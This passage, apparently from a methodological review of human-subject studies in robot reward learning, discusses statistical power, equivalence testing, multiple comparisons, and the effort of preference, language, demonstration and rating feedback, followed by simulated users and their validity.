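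When carry-over is certain, a study needs separate groups. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to follow a scoring rule that they could not be expected to forget, so they randomly assigned each participant to one group. If someone failed the attention or comprehension checks, a new participant answered the same set of queries. Each group therefore answered the same queries, and the researchers could compare the answers pair by pair. But the roughly 500 answers in each group came from only 10 people, so treating them as independent in a statistical test would overstate the evidence.

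Another option is to mix queries from two methods in a single session, as Bıyık and colleagues did. Software can record the time, answer and ease rating for each query and sort them by method. NASA-TLX scores can't be separated this way because participants give one score for the whole session. A score of 30 could mean that both methods have a workload of 30, or that one has 20 and the other 40.

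A study that needs both workload scores and ease ratings could start with one block per method, each followed by the NASA-TLX, and end with a short mixed block for the ease ratings. In the mixed block, each method should learn only from answers to its own queries. Otherwise, good queries from one method would improve the other's accuracy.

### How many participants

The power of a study is the chance that it will find a statistically significant difference when there really is a difference of a particular size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They express the size as a standardized difference $d$, the difference in means divided by a standard deviation. For a within-subjects comparison of two conditions, also called a paired design, this is the standard deviation of the participants' individual differences. For separate groups, it is the standard deviation within a group. For a test at the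 usual 5% level, good approximations are

$$n_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{7.85}{d^2} + 2, \qquad n_{\text{per group}} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2} + 1$$

Solving these for $d$ gives the smallest difference that a study can find with 80% power:

| Participants (total if paired, or in each group) | Paired design | Two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 46 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
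| 100 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Twelve participants, a common number in the studies above, are enough to detect only large effects, though a study of that size is not unusually small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a survey of papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, in which the median sample was 20 people and a quarter of samples had 46 or more.

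The comparison of preference queries with physical demonstrations shows what this means in practice. Mean raw TLX was 17.4 for one group of 12 and 24.2 for the other, with $t = 1.31$. The statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error is 6.8 / 1.31 = 5.2 points. The standardized difference is

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 1.31 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{12}} \approx 0.5$$

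The 95% confidence interval is 6.8 ± 2.07 × 5.2, or about −4 to 18 points, so preference queries might be anywhere from slightly more demanding than demonstrations to much less demanding. If the true difference were equal to the observed one, a study of this size would detect it less than a quarter of the time, and 80% power would require about 55 people per group.

Researchers planning a new study would do better to start from the smallest difference that would matter to users than from that number, since an estimate with such a wide interval could easily be far off. The standard deviation within the groups was about 12.7 points, so detecting a 10-point difference would take about 27 people per group and detecting a 5-point difference about 100. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024), which compared ways for a robot to behave around pedestrians, shows how quickly the required sample can grow. It estimated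 that distinguishing a robot with both body language and speech from one with neither would take 22 participants, while distinguishing body language from speech would take 6,902.

Whether a sample is large enough also depends on the measure. With 25 participants, *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) reports a 41% chance of clearly supporting one of its hypotheses and a 90.3% chance for a different measure in its follow-up experiment. These figures are based on the study's own results, so they are as uncertain as those results.

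Ranking studies need more participants than researchers might expect. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* measured agreement between participants with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. In its power analysis, detecting a W of 0.10 among four options required 37 participants. In the coffee study, W is 4.30 / (12 × 3) = 0.12, which would take about 31 participants to detect reliably. The study had 12, so the absence of a significant preference for explanations is weak evidence that people don't care.

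### Showing that two workloads are equal

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they are usually also compatible with many other differences, such as the 18 points at the far end of the interval above. Smaller and noisier studies are more likely to find "no significant difference", so treating such results as proof of equality would favor worse studies.

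In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that there is a difference large enough to matter. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference below $-\Delta$ and one to rule out a difference above $+\Delta$. *Motivated Reasoning and Blame* (2020) explains that only passing both tests supports the conclusion that an effect is negligible. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having the whole 90% confidence interval lie between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

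For raw TLX, an equivalence margin of 5 points seems defensible, because the average would change by that much if every item moved one step on the 21-position scale. The 90% interval for the difference between preference queries and demonstrations runs from about −2 to 16 points, so the study shows neither a difference nor equivalence. Without the physical demand item, the interval runs from about −7 to 13. Merker and colleagues accurately report that they found no evidence of increased cognitive workload with preference queries, but this doesn't show that the mental effort was the same.

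The effect of the informed prior comes closer to fitting within the margin. Without explanations, the difference between the priors is 0.4 points, with a 90% interval of roughly −4 to 4.5 points. This interval appears to just fit within the margin, but the published figures are too heavily rounded to be sure. A margin chosen after seeing the data is also less convincing than one set in advance.

A finding of equivalence depends on precision as much as on the size of the difference. In *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024), ratings of willingness to read more news differed by 0.010 on a 5-point scale, but the standard error was 0.124, so the result narrowly failed an equivalence test with a margin of ±0.20. Credibility ratings differed by slightly more, 0.014, but passed because their standard error was 0.060. *Direct Preference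 Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two systems whose ratings differed by 0.115. The 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, within the margin of ±0.25, so the systems met the criterion for equivalence even though one was probably slightly better.

An equivalence test can't succeed with too few participants. *Blur Effects on User Performance in Target-Pointing Tasks* (2026) ran 40 such tests on six participants with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, and none showed equivalence. The researchers attribute this to the small sample, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. With six people, the 90% interval extends 0.82 standard deviations on either side of the mean, about four times the margin, so the tests would have failed even if the averages had been identical. Passing would require at least 70 participants.

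If preference queries and demonstrations were equally demanding, showing that their average workload scores differ by less than 5 points, with 80% power, would take about 110 people in each group. A within-subjects design would need about 24 people in total if the differences between each person's two scores had a standard deviation of 8 points. Researchers who hope to claim that a method improves accuracy "without extra effort" therefore have a strong reason to have the same people use both methods.

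### Many scales and many tests

A study of effort can easily involve a dozen statistical tests. The coffee study varied the prior and the explanations, so each measure led to three tests, one for each factor and one for their interaction. With three rating scales and the NASA-TLX, that makes 12 tests. If none of these effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. Measures of effort usually rise and fall together, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

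The simplest protection is to name one primary measure before collecting data. Merker and colleagues stated six hypotheses about accuracy, ease, understanding, expression and preference, but none about workload, so their workload result is a secondary finding, even if it is prominent in a discussion of effort.

The Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042 for 12 tests. The effects of explanations on ease and workload meet this threshold (both p = 0.002), but the effect on how well participants understood the purpose of the queries does not (p = 0.026). Neither does the apparent dependence of the ease effect on the prior (p = 0.025). Schrum and colleagues recommend a correction when several measures test one hypothesis. The coffee study had a separate hypothesis for each scale, so reporting the uncorrected values is defensible,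 but the findings on ease and workload are still more reliable than the other two.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also reduces power, so it calls for a larger sample. Under the uninformed prior, the standardized difference in workload with and without explanations is 0.89. The p-value for this comparison would be about 0.01 uncorrected, but it was 0.044 after the Tukey correction for comparing every pair of the four conditions. With that correction, 12 participants would detect an effect of this size only about half the time, instead of the 80% that the earlier formula suggests.

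Schrum and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that used rating questions and appeared at the main human-robot interaction conference from 2016 to 2019. They judged that only three had designed and tested their scales properly. More than half didn't report checking the assumptions of their statistical tests. About 11% tested related items separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, and when the reviewers applied a Bonferroni correction to those papers, an average of 40% of the results stopped being significant.

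Their standard was strict. For instance, they counted it as an error to report a mean for a single item, because the steps between answers may not be equal. They acknowledge that specialists disagree about many of these rules and that they had broken some of them in their own work. The choice of test matters more in small studies, though. They cite evidence that, with 5 to 15 participants, the t-test gives more false positives than a rank-based alternative.

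They also recommend at least four items for each quality a study measures. The coffee study used two per scale, so each participant gave 48 answers over eight tasks, plus 24 for the NASA-TLX. Four per scale would have meant 96 answers, or 120 with the NASA-TLX. At the two or three seconds per item that Schrum and colleagues quote, all 120 would take four to six minutes, which is manageable.

Asking four questions after every query would be impractical. According to research cited by Schrum and colleagues, a single item is acceptable for measuring something simple and unambiguous, and the ease of choosing between two paths arguably qualifies. For broader qualities such as trust or usability, an existing scale is usually better than a new one. The HRI Scale Database rates published scales on 13 questions about how their creators developed and validated them.

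Whatever scales they use, researchers should publish the exact wording and result of every item, including those that showed no significant effect. Readers who see only the significant results can't tell how many tests the researchers ran.

### A checklist for judging a paper

- Whose reward did participants teach? If the researchers assigned it, look for how participants learned it and whether anyone checked that they understood. If it was their own, look for a measure of accuracy that doesn't rely on politeness.
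- What did the researchers hold equal, and would another budget change the winner? A graph of accuracy against both queries and minutes answers this.
- Did the same people use every method? If so, the paper should give the orders and the amount of practice. If not, it should say how the researchers assigned people to groups.
- Could using one method have changed how people responded to the next?
- Does each score belong to the method it describes? One NASA-TLX score for a mixed session can't support a claim about either method.
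- Did the analysis count people or answers? Twelve people who answer 20 queries each are still 12 people.
- How small a difference could the study have detected, and did the researchers choose the sample size with that in mind?
- Where the paper reports no difference, how wide is the confidence interval? A claim of equal effort needs a margin, preferably one that the researchers set in advance.
- Which measure was the primary one, and did the researchers name it before they saw the data?
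- How many tests did they run, including any they mention only in an appendix, and do the main results survive a correction?
- Does the paper print every questionnaire item and report every result?
- How many participants did the researchers exclude, and did those people report a higher workload?
- Does the kind of effort in the headline match the kind that the researchers measured?

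## Comparing demonstrations, choices, ratings and language for effort

### Typed language and pairwise choices

Someone who sees the coffee robot pass too close to her laptop could pick the better of two paths or type "stay further from the laptop". Typing takes longer than clicking, but it also tells the robot what was wrong. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of input in a study at the University of Southern California. Ten participants taught a robot arm to take a spoon from the wall above a stove while avoiding a pan. With language, they watched one motion per query and typed how it should change, for instance "move faster". With choices, they watched two motions per query and picked the better one. Everyone answered 20 queries with each method. Half of the participants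 started with language and half with choices.

The software turns a comment into a kind of choice. It represents each motion by a list of numbers, $\phi$, and each comment by another, $\psi$, so that adding the two describes the motion the person is asking for. The usual Bradley-Terry model then applies:

$$P(\text{improved over shown}) = \frac{e^{r(\phi+\psi)}}{e^{r(\phi+\psi)} + e^{r(\phi)}}$$

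Here $r$ is the learned reward. The learning method also assumes that people mention what matters most to them, so it ranks the improvement they asked for above those they could have asked for instead. A single comment can therefore provide more information about the reward than a single choice.

| Measure | Language | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per query | 11.3% less than choices | |
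| Participants satisfied with time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Participants satisfied with convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Participants satisfied with adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Participants voted nine to one for language as more time-efficient, but the recorded times were 11.3% shorter with language, and the researchers report no significance test for this difference. The saving seems too small to explain the vote. Participants may have been thinking of how long the robot took to learn instead of how long each answer took. After every five queries, they rated the best motion the robot had learned so far, and these ratings were higher overall with language (p < 0.05).

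Two more people found choices convenient than found language convenient, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Language's lead on time efficiency is much harder to attribute to chance (p is about 0.01 or 0.02 on a sign test, depending on whether the one person who ticked choices also ticked language). The safest conclusion is that participants found language faster but not more convenient.

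The number of clips could explain both results. Suppose each clip lasts 10 seconds and a choice query takes 30 seconds, 20 to watch both clips and 10 to decide and click. A language query that is 11.3% shorter takes 26.6 seconds, 10 to watch one clip and 16.6 to think and type. Language would be faster overall even though answering took two-thirds longer. If participants watched the clips one after the other, this pattern holds whenever one clip lasts more than 11.3% of the total time for a choice query.

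A fairer test of language would show everyone the same sequence of motions. One group could comment on each motion, another could score it, and a third could say whether it was better than the one before. Twenty choices would need 21 motions instead of 40. People in the third group would have to remember the previous motion, and the software would be less able to pick informative pairs, but any remaining difference in time would come from the type of answer.

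Practice may also have favoured language. The same ten people had just typed comments in another study to improve a single motion, for up to ten rounds or until they were satisfied. They had no similar practice with choices, and the researchers acknowledge that the earlier study may have introduced bias. Participants also rated their own experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5 on average, so they probably knew better than most people which comments a robot could use.

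In that earlier study, some participants were satisfied after a few rounds and others only after many, so the average number of rounds would describe few of them well. The researchers suggest that the robot's 32 available motions may not have included what some people wanted. If so, more comments would not have helped those participants.

Before any participant arrived, the researchers also collected 321 motions and 496 sentences to train the software to relate comments to motions. A language model wrote most of the sentences as variations of others. The session times exclude this work, which falls on the developer. Even with this training, the software can only process comments about objects that appeared in the training data.

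The researchers also report that language scored 23.9% higher on average in the final survey, which covered how quickly the robot adapted, whether participants noticed it learning, and how this affected their experience and trust. The figure is evidence that people liked teaching with language, but it doesn't measure effort.

### Three ways to demonstrate the same task

Demonstrations can take very different amounts of effort depending on how people give them. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people demonstrate three tasks to a robot arm by guiding it with their hands (kinesthetic teaching), steering it with a gamepad's joysticks, or moving a hand in front of a sensor. People using the sensor closed their hand to take control of the arm and opened it to let go, so they could reposition their hand without moving the robot.

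Participants gave 168 demonstrations in total. The robot normally replayed each one at least three times, and the researchers recorded how often it completed the task. The table gives the average demonstration length and the replay success rate.

| Task | Guiding by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a bowl | 17.4 s, 88.0% | 26.1 s, 99.2% | 38.2 s, 92.7% |
| Touch a point with a probe | 19.5 s, 83.0% | 39.2 s, 80.3% | 41.6 s, 72.2% |
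| Wrap a cable | 24.0 s, 58.1% | 65.3 s, 53.1% | 74.8 s, 48.8% |

Guiding the arm by hand was fastest on every task, and its advantage was larger when participants had to turn the gripper precisely or keep it moving along a fixture. The joystick produced the most reliable demonstrations of picking up the peg, which mostly required moving down from above, but it took 50% longer than hand guiding.

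Guiding by hand also had the best workload ratings, except for physical demand. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated mental demand at 1.71 for guiding, 3.86 for the joystick and 3.71 for gestures. They rated frustration at 2.14, 3.57 and 3.00, respectively. The joystick had the lowest physical demand, at 1.57.

All three methods are demonstrations, and none requires people to watch clips, so these differences come from the interface. Rescaled to a range of 0 to 100, mental demand differs by about 36 points between guiding by hand and using the joystick. In the coffee studies by Merker and colleagues, physical demonstrations and preference queries differed by only 2.6 points on the five non-physical NASA-TLX items. The scales and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a claim about how demanding demonstrations are should at least specify which controller was used.

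The questionnaire was a modified NASA-TLX. It asked how satisfied participants were with the quality of their teaching, and the researchers subtracted this answer from 8 before averaging it with the other four. It left out the item on time pressure, so the scores don't measure whether people felt rushed during a 65-second joystick demonstration.

The averages also suggest that one of the eight questionnaires is missing, since 1.71 and 3.86 are possible averages of seven whole-number answers but not of eight. With so few people, prior experience could matter too. Five of the eight participants had never guided a robot by hand, and seven had never controlled one with gestures. The researchers call the questionnaire results exploratory.

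Every respondent picked guiding by hand as the easiest method, but only five preferred it for future use, and two preferred gestures.

Vanc and colleagues tested whether the robot could repeat a motion, not whether it could learn a reward function from it. The interface could matter more for reward learning. Joystick users moved the arm in separate steps, and gesture users made untidy movements when they tried to turn the gripper. A replay can succeed despite these pauses and detours, but a reward learner might mistake them for things the person wanted.

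### Choosing, ranking and setting limits

How long people take to answer a query can be a poor measure of how hard they find it. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, recruited 21 online crowd workers to find a magazine cover among AI-generated images. Each task described the balance of realism and vivid colour that the magazine wanted. Workers saw new images each round until they found one that matched.

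Every worker used four kinds of feedback. They chose between two images, ranked a whole set, ranked part of a set, and moved sliders to set a target and a strict limit for each quality. At the end, they rated each kind from 1 to 5.

| Feedback | Mental effort | Seconds per answer | Expressiveness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 2.75 | 2.8 | 3.20 | 3.83 |
| Full ranking | 2.25 | 11.5 | 2.58 | 3.50 |
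| Partial ranking | 3.00 | 16.7 | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| Targets and limits | 3.75 | 9.7 | 4.25 | 4.50 |

A full ranking took about four times as long as a choice but had the lowest rating for mental effort. Setting targets and limits was faster than full or partial ranking but had the highest mental effort rating. Partial ranking was slowest, probably because workers first had to decide which images to rank.

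One possible explanation is that workers rated the whole search. A choice between two images gives the software little information, so workers might need many quick answers to reach a good cover and remember the search as tiring. Measuring time per bit of information also changes the comparison. If a set had four images, there would be 24 possible rankings, so one ranking could give up to 4.6 bits. That would be 2.5 seconds per bit, compared with 2.8 for a choice.

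However, the difference in effort between choices and full rankings may not be real. The researchers report no test comparing the two, only tests comparing targets and limits with the other three types of feedback, all of which were significant. The four effort scores are also exact quarters, which 21 whole-number answers can't average to. The scores probably come from a smaller group, perhaps the workers who completed the study twice, since the researchers used only second attempts for some results to reduce the effect of novelty.

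Chen and colleagues also measured how long people kept searching after the software had shown them a good enough image. They divided the round number in which such an image first appeared by the total number of rounds. If it appeared in round 4 and the worker stopped after round 5, the score is 0.8. None of the usual questionnaires measures this effort, which people waste because they aren't sure they have seen the best option. But if the image appeared in round 9 and the worker stopped after round 10, the score is higher, at 0.9, despite twice as many rounds, so studies should always report the total number of rounds with the score.

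When workers used targets and limits four times in a row, their score on this measure rose to 0.82, significantly higher than for the other kinds of feedback. This isn't a fair comparison, because workers had extra practice only with targets and limits. The study also compared whole systems. With targets and limits, the software chose images differently and pointed out promising ones that workers might have overlooked. When it didn't point these out, the average score was 0.62 instead of 0.80. Some of the trust in the sliders may therefore come from these other differences in the software.

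More demanding feedback can still be worthwhile in specialist work. In a separate test, one expert planned internal radiotherapy for three past patients, with 30 minutes per search and six goals to balance. On a scale where 1 matches the clinically approved plan, the average was 1.11 when the expert set targets and limits and 0.80 when the expert made choices. Unlike the coffee drinker, who probably has no such numbers in mind, a specialist who already knows the safe dose limits can set them directly instead of conveying them one comparison at a time.

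### Getting more from the same pair of clips

Sliders can collect a more detailed answer without showing more clips. In two online experiments, Wilde and colleagues compared a 21-position slider with buttons for "A", "B" and "About Equal". Participants watched pairs of videos of a robot serving a drink and answered 10 queries with each method. The first experiment, with 18 people, used randomly selected pairs, and the second, with 14, used pairs selected by information gain.

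The researchers had expected people to find both inputs equally easy, but participants rated the buttons slightly but consistently easier (p < 0.01). They didn't rate the slider as significantly more expressive. Each query showed two videos, whichever input participants used. The study didn't report answer times.

The slider improved predictions of how participants would answer 10 further queries (p < 0.001). In the main analysis, participants also gave those answers with the slider, which may have helped a learner trained on slider positions. Participants' ratings of the robot's final behaviour did not differ significantly between the inputs.

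The researchers conclude that the slider's better learning outweighs its small loss of ease, but that depends on what users gain from it. With 10 queries per method, participants did slightly harder work with the slider and noticed no clear improvement in the robot. The case for the slider would be stronger if it let them stop after, say, six queries, because they would then watch eight fewer videos. A study would have to vary the number of queries to test whether users could stop earlier.

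Researchers can also get a richer answer by asking people why they prefer one option. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had 10 people teach a simulated car how to drive. In one condition, participants only chose between two drives. In the other, they also named the feature most responsible for their preference, such as speed or distance to other cars, but could skip this question if they were unsure. They answered 20 queries of each kind, then compared the resulting behaviour in 10 new scenes. They chose the car trained with the feature question 74% of the time.

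Both conditions had the same number of queries and clips, but participants gave up to 40 answers in one and 20 in the other. A choice among seven features can also provide up to 2.8 bits of information, while a choice between two drives can provide up to one. The number of queries therefore doesn't reflect the difference in how much work people did or how much information they gave.

Whether the extra question is worth asking depends partly on how long the clips are. Suppose a pair of clips takes 20 seconds to watch, the choice takes 3 seconds and naming a feature takes 5. The extra question makes each query 22% longer. If people compare still images that take 2 seconds to look at, the same question doubles the length of each query.

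The feature question may have made the choices easier. In a pilot with a few people, Basu and colleagues estimated a rationality coefficient of 1.6 for choices alone and 5.65 for choices with a feature question. If two drives' rewards differ by 0.3, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that people pick the better one 62% of the time with choices alone and 84% with the added question. The researchers note that their algorithm also selected different pairs when it asked for a feature, tending to pick drives that differed in only a few ways. Those pairs may simply have been easier to judge.

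Participants in the main study agreed that the feature questions were useful (5.8 out of 7) and improved their ability to compare drives (6.3). The researchers didn't measure time or workload. The October study by Merker and colleagues offers some support, because workload fell when the robot named a feature before people chose. But the robot decided which feature mattered in that study, whereas participants decided this themselves in the main study.

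### Interfaces for comparing clips

The video player can change how much effort a choice takes. Two 10-second clips take 20 seconds to watch one after the other but only 10 side by side, as long as the person can follow both. Wilde and colleagues gave participants a button that restarted both videos together, which makes it easier to see where two paths separate. They didn't compare this player with a simpler one, so their ease ratings can't show how much the button helped.

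The circular chart in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison* lets people compare groups of behaviours instead of pairs, which changes the unit of effort as well as the layout. If someone prefers one group of five behaviours to another group of five, the software can record 25 pairwise preferences from one answer. However, the person may have watched only two or three clips from each group and guessed that the rest were similar. Studies should therefore log which clips people opened and for how long, so that researchers can separate the saving in answers from a loss of attention.

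A fair test of two interface designs would use the same clips, questions and learning algorithm with both. Otherwise, researchers could attribute an improvement to a better screen when it came from a method that selects clearer pairs, or vice versa.

### Are choices really easier?

Many papers assume that choices are easy for users. Basu and colleagues describe them as "much easier for users" than demonstrations, but their study did not include demonstrations. Hirota and colleagues also describe choices as easy compared with demonstrations and cite Bıyık and colleagues, whose participants did not rate training with choices as significantly easier.

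Some demonstrations are likely to be difficult because a robot arm has many joints to coordinate and a person may be unable to reach it safely. Basu and colleagues also mention that people may not know what they want until they see it. In earlier work, they found that people expected to want a self-driving car that drove like them but preferred a more cautious one. Even an easy demonstration may therefore teach the robot something other than what the person wants.

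The evidence depends on both the alternative and the kind of effort:

| Choices compared with | Kind of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a robot arm by hand | Physical demand | Choices lower, in the coffee studies |
| Guiding a robot arm by hand | Other NASA-TLX items | No clear difference, in the coffee studies |
| Typed language | Time per query | Choices slower, with twice as many clips (Hirota and colleagues) |
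| Typed language | Convenience | Choices slightly ahead, possibly by chance (Hirota and colleagues) |
| Slider | Ease | Choices easier (Wilde and colleagues) |
| Targets and limits | Mental effort and time per answer | Choices lower on both (Chen and colleagues) |
| Full ranking | Mental effort | Choices slightly higher, with no test reported (Chen and colleagues) |

Choices have the clearest advantage over inputs that ask people to give a number. They also clearly require less physical effort than moving a robot. The evidence that choices are mentally easier than demonstrations is much weaker, and in Koppol and colleagues' lunar lander task, demonstrations were among the easiest inputs to use.

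The claim may well be wrong about time for people who can guide the robot by hand. The demonstrations that Vanc and colleagues recorded took 17 to 24 seconds on average, while participants in the vibration study needed about 19 seconds for each comparison, and a learner usually needs many more comparisons than demonstrations. These times come from different tasks and leave out practice and resetting the robot, so a study would need to time both inputs on the same task to test the claim.

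None of the studies in the table compared choices with scores for single clips. The slider comes closest, but participants use it to show how much better one clip is than another, so they still have to watch two. Scoring requires only one clip, so it might save time as a typed comment does, even if people find it harder to decide between a 6 and a 7. Hirota and colleagues already had participants score four learned motions per method, from 1 to 5, to track how well the robot was learning. Timing those scores and asking how easy they were to give would have added a third input to the comparison with almost no extra work for participants.

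## Testing with simulated users and checking the results against people

The studies in the previous section recruited between 8 and 21 people to compare a handful of inputs. Comparing ten methods on eight tasks at five query budgets would mean 400 combinations, far more than most labs could test with participants. Simulated users make such comparisons practical, which is why many claims that a method needs fewer queries are first based on simulations. Whether these claims hold for people depends largely on how closely the simulated users' mistakes resemble those of real users.

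### How simulated users make mistakes

An oracle adds up the true reward of each clip and always picks the higher total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, argued that this is unrealistic and built a benchmark with five less perfect alternatives. All of them start from one formula:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A}}{e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A} + e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^B}}$$

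Here $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps in the clip, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight earlier steps get. With $\gamma = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry model, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it becomes the oracle. The table applies each simulated user to the two coffee paths from the first section, with rewards of 0.78 for A and 0.88 for B. The thresholds in the last two rows are invented.

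| Simulated user | How it differs from the oracle | Answer for the coffee paths |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | | B every time |
| Noisy chooser | Answers at random according to the formula, with $\beta = 1$ | B 52% of the time |
| Mistaken | Gives the opposite answer 10% of the time | B 90% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives later steps more weight, with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Whichever path ends better |
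| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips score below a threshold | No answer, if the threshold is 0.9 |
| Indifferent | Answers "equal" if the totals are closer than a threshold | "Equal", if the threshold is 0.15 |

The short-sighted user represents someone who mainly remembers how a clip ended. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step has less than 1% of the last step's weight.

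The noisy user mostly gets close calls wrong, while the mistaken user is just as likely to get an obvious choice wrong, like someone who clicks the wrong button. The noisy user's error rate also depends on the scale of the rewards. With $\beta = 1$, a reward difference of 0.1 gives 52% correct answers and a difference of 5 gives 99%. Readers can't tell from $\beta$ alone how often the simulated user was wrong, so a paper should also report the error rate.

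Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well with correct answers but often poorly with the noisy and mistaken users. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, the skipping and indifferent users were more useful than the oracle, possibly because the oracle always picks a better clip, even when the difference is too small to matter, while an answer of "equal" indicates that the clips are about equally good. A study that forces participants to choose may therefore lose useful information.

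Simulated users can also give ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, the program sorts clips into classes by their true return (the total reward over a clip). In some experiments it also changes the classes, making fine distinctions between poor clips early on and then merging them into a single low class once the robot improves, the way people adjust their standards.

Real people probably combine several of these habits. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to isolate its effect, and they note that real behaviour may not match any single variant. Their six simulated users also keep the same settings throughout a session, so none of them gets tired, learns the task or stops paying attention.

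### What a simulation can estimate

Simulations can estimate well how many answers a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, provided people's answers resemble the simulated ones. Researchers can plot accuracy against the number of queries and repeat the simulation many times. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to test a method that learns from about ten labelled pairs of clips. The method uses a video model to find unlabelled pairs that resemble the labelled ones and gives them the same labels. Without the copied labels, a standard learner needed roughly 50 to 100 answers on walking tasks, and about 1,000 on robot-arm tasks, to match training on the true reward.

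These curves are comparable across papers only if the papers measure accuracy in the same way. Lee and colleagues divide the robot's return by the return it gets when trained on the true reward. A score of 1 therefore means the robot did as well as it does when trained on the true reward. Scores above 1 are possible because training on the true reward may not produce the best available behaviour.

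A simulation can't measure time, workload or usability. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* gave every method the same number of simulated answers, although a person has to watch two clips for each comparison and only one for each rating. The paper points this out, but only a study with people could show whether ratings take half as long. Its human study, with eight participants, found a mean workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 18 out of 100. Participants gave only ratings, so this doesn't show that comparisons would have been harder.

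Query counts from simulated users can also leave out answers that a real user would have to give. Lee and colleagues tuned the settings of each algorithm separately for each task. This takes no human effort when a program supplies the answers, but with a real user, every tuning trial that needed new answers would add to the total number of answers. A paper that reports ten queries should also report how many more were used to find settings that work with ten.

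A simulated user may also rely on information that a person can't see. Christiano and colleagues used robot tasks whose standard reward functions penalize large torques, the turning forces in the joints. They removed this penalty because people can't see torque in a video. With the original reward, a simulated user's answers would have depended partly on torque, making them a poor guide to what people could teach.

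### Circular tests

A simulation is circular when the simulated user answers according to the same choice model that the learner uses to interpret the answers. Suppose a simulated coffee drinker follows the Bradley-Terry model, with weights of 0.8 for distance from herself and 0.6 for distance from the laptop. If the learner assumes the same model, enough varied queries will bring the alignment score close to 1, because every answer fits the learner's assumptions.

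A real person with the same weights might ignore the laptop whenever two paths differ in their distance from her, and pick the one farther away. The learner would then settle on weights of 1 and 0, as if only the first feature mattered, for an alignment score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8. More queries would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong weights. If the simulation predicted an alignment of 0.95 after 25 queries, this person's answers would not produce that score even after 2,500.

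*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* includes a circular test and a check against people. It compares the usual preference model, which adds up rewards, with the regret model, which is based on the quality of decisions. In the circular test, each model learned from answers it had produced itself, across 100 variants of the researchers' delivery game. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often with every number of answers, and its advantage in average return was statistically significant in 86% of the comparisons.

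This experiment shows that people who judged by regret would be easier to learn from than people who added up rewards, but not which group real people resemble. The researchers similarly describe it as a test of how well each model could do if people followed it perfectly.

They then trained both models on the human answers from the delivery game, split into equal parts to see how much data each model needed. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model reached near-optimal behaviour more often. With about 180 or more, both models always reached it, though the regret model's average return was still higher in nearly every case. The researchers had also collected a second batch of answers purely to help the usual model, which did worse than random behaviour without them. The human data confirmed the regret model's advantage, which the circular test had shown but could not confirm on its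 own.

A less circular simulation uses one model to produce the answers and another to learn from them. Lee and colleagues did this with their mistaken and short-sighted users. The learner assumed the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and had no information about the kind of mistakes in the data. But all six of their simulated users judge a clip by its rewards, with or without extra weight on the ending. A stronger test would add users who judge by regret, or who take shortcuts as the coffee drinker does.

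### Level, ranking and gain

Suppose a simulation finds that method X reaches a normalized reward of 0.90 after 20 queries and method Y reaches 0.80. This result gives three predictions for people: each method's level of performance, the ranking (X above Y), and a gain of 0.10 from using X. If a study with people then finds 0.78 for X and 0.74 for Y, the predicted ranking was right, but both predicted levels were too high and the predicted gain was 2.5 times the observed gain. Each prediction can fail separately, but papers often treat a successful human test as support for all three.

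#### Is the level right?

Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with simulated answers from an oracle in 2017. On simulated robot tasks, 700 human answers were about as useful as 350 to 700 oracle answers. On most Atari games, human answers did about as well as the same number of oracle answers or slightly worse, and often only matched 40% fewer, so that 5,500 human answers were as useful as 3,300 from the oracle. A person would need about two to three hours to give the additional 2,200 answers.

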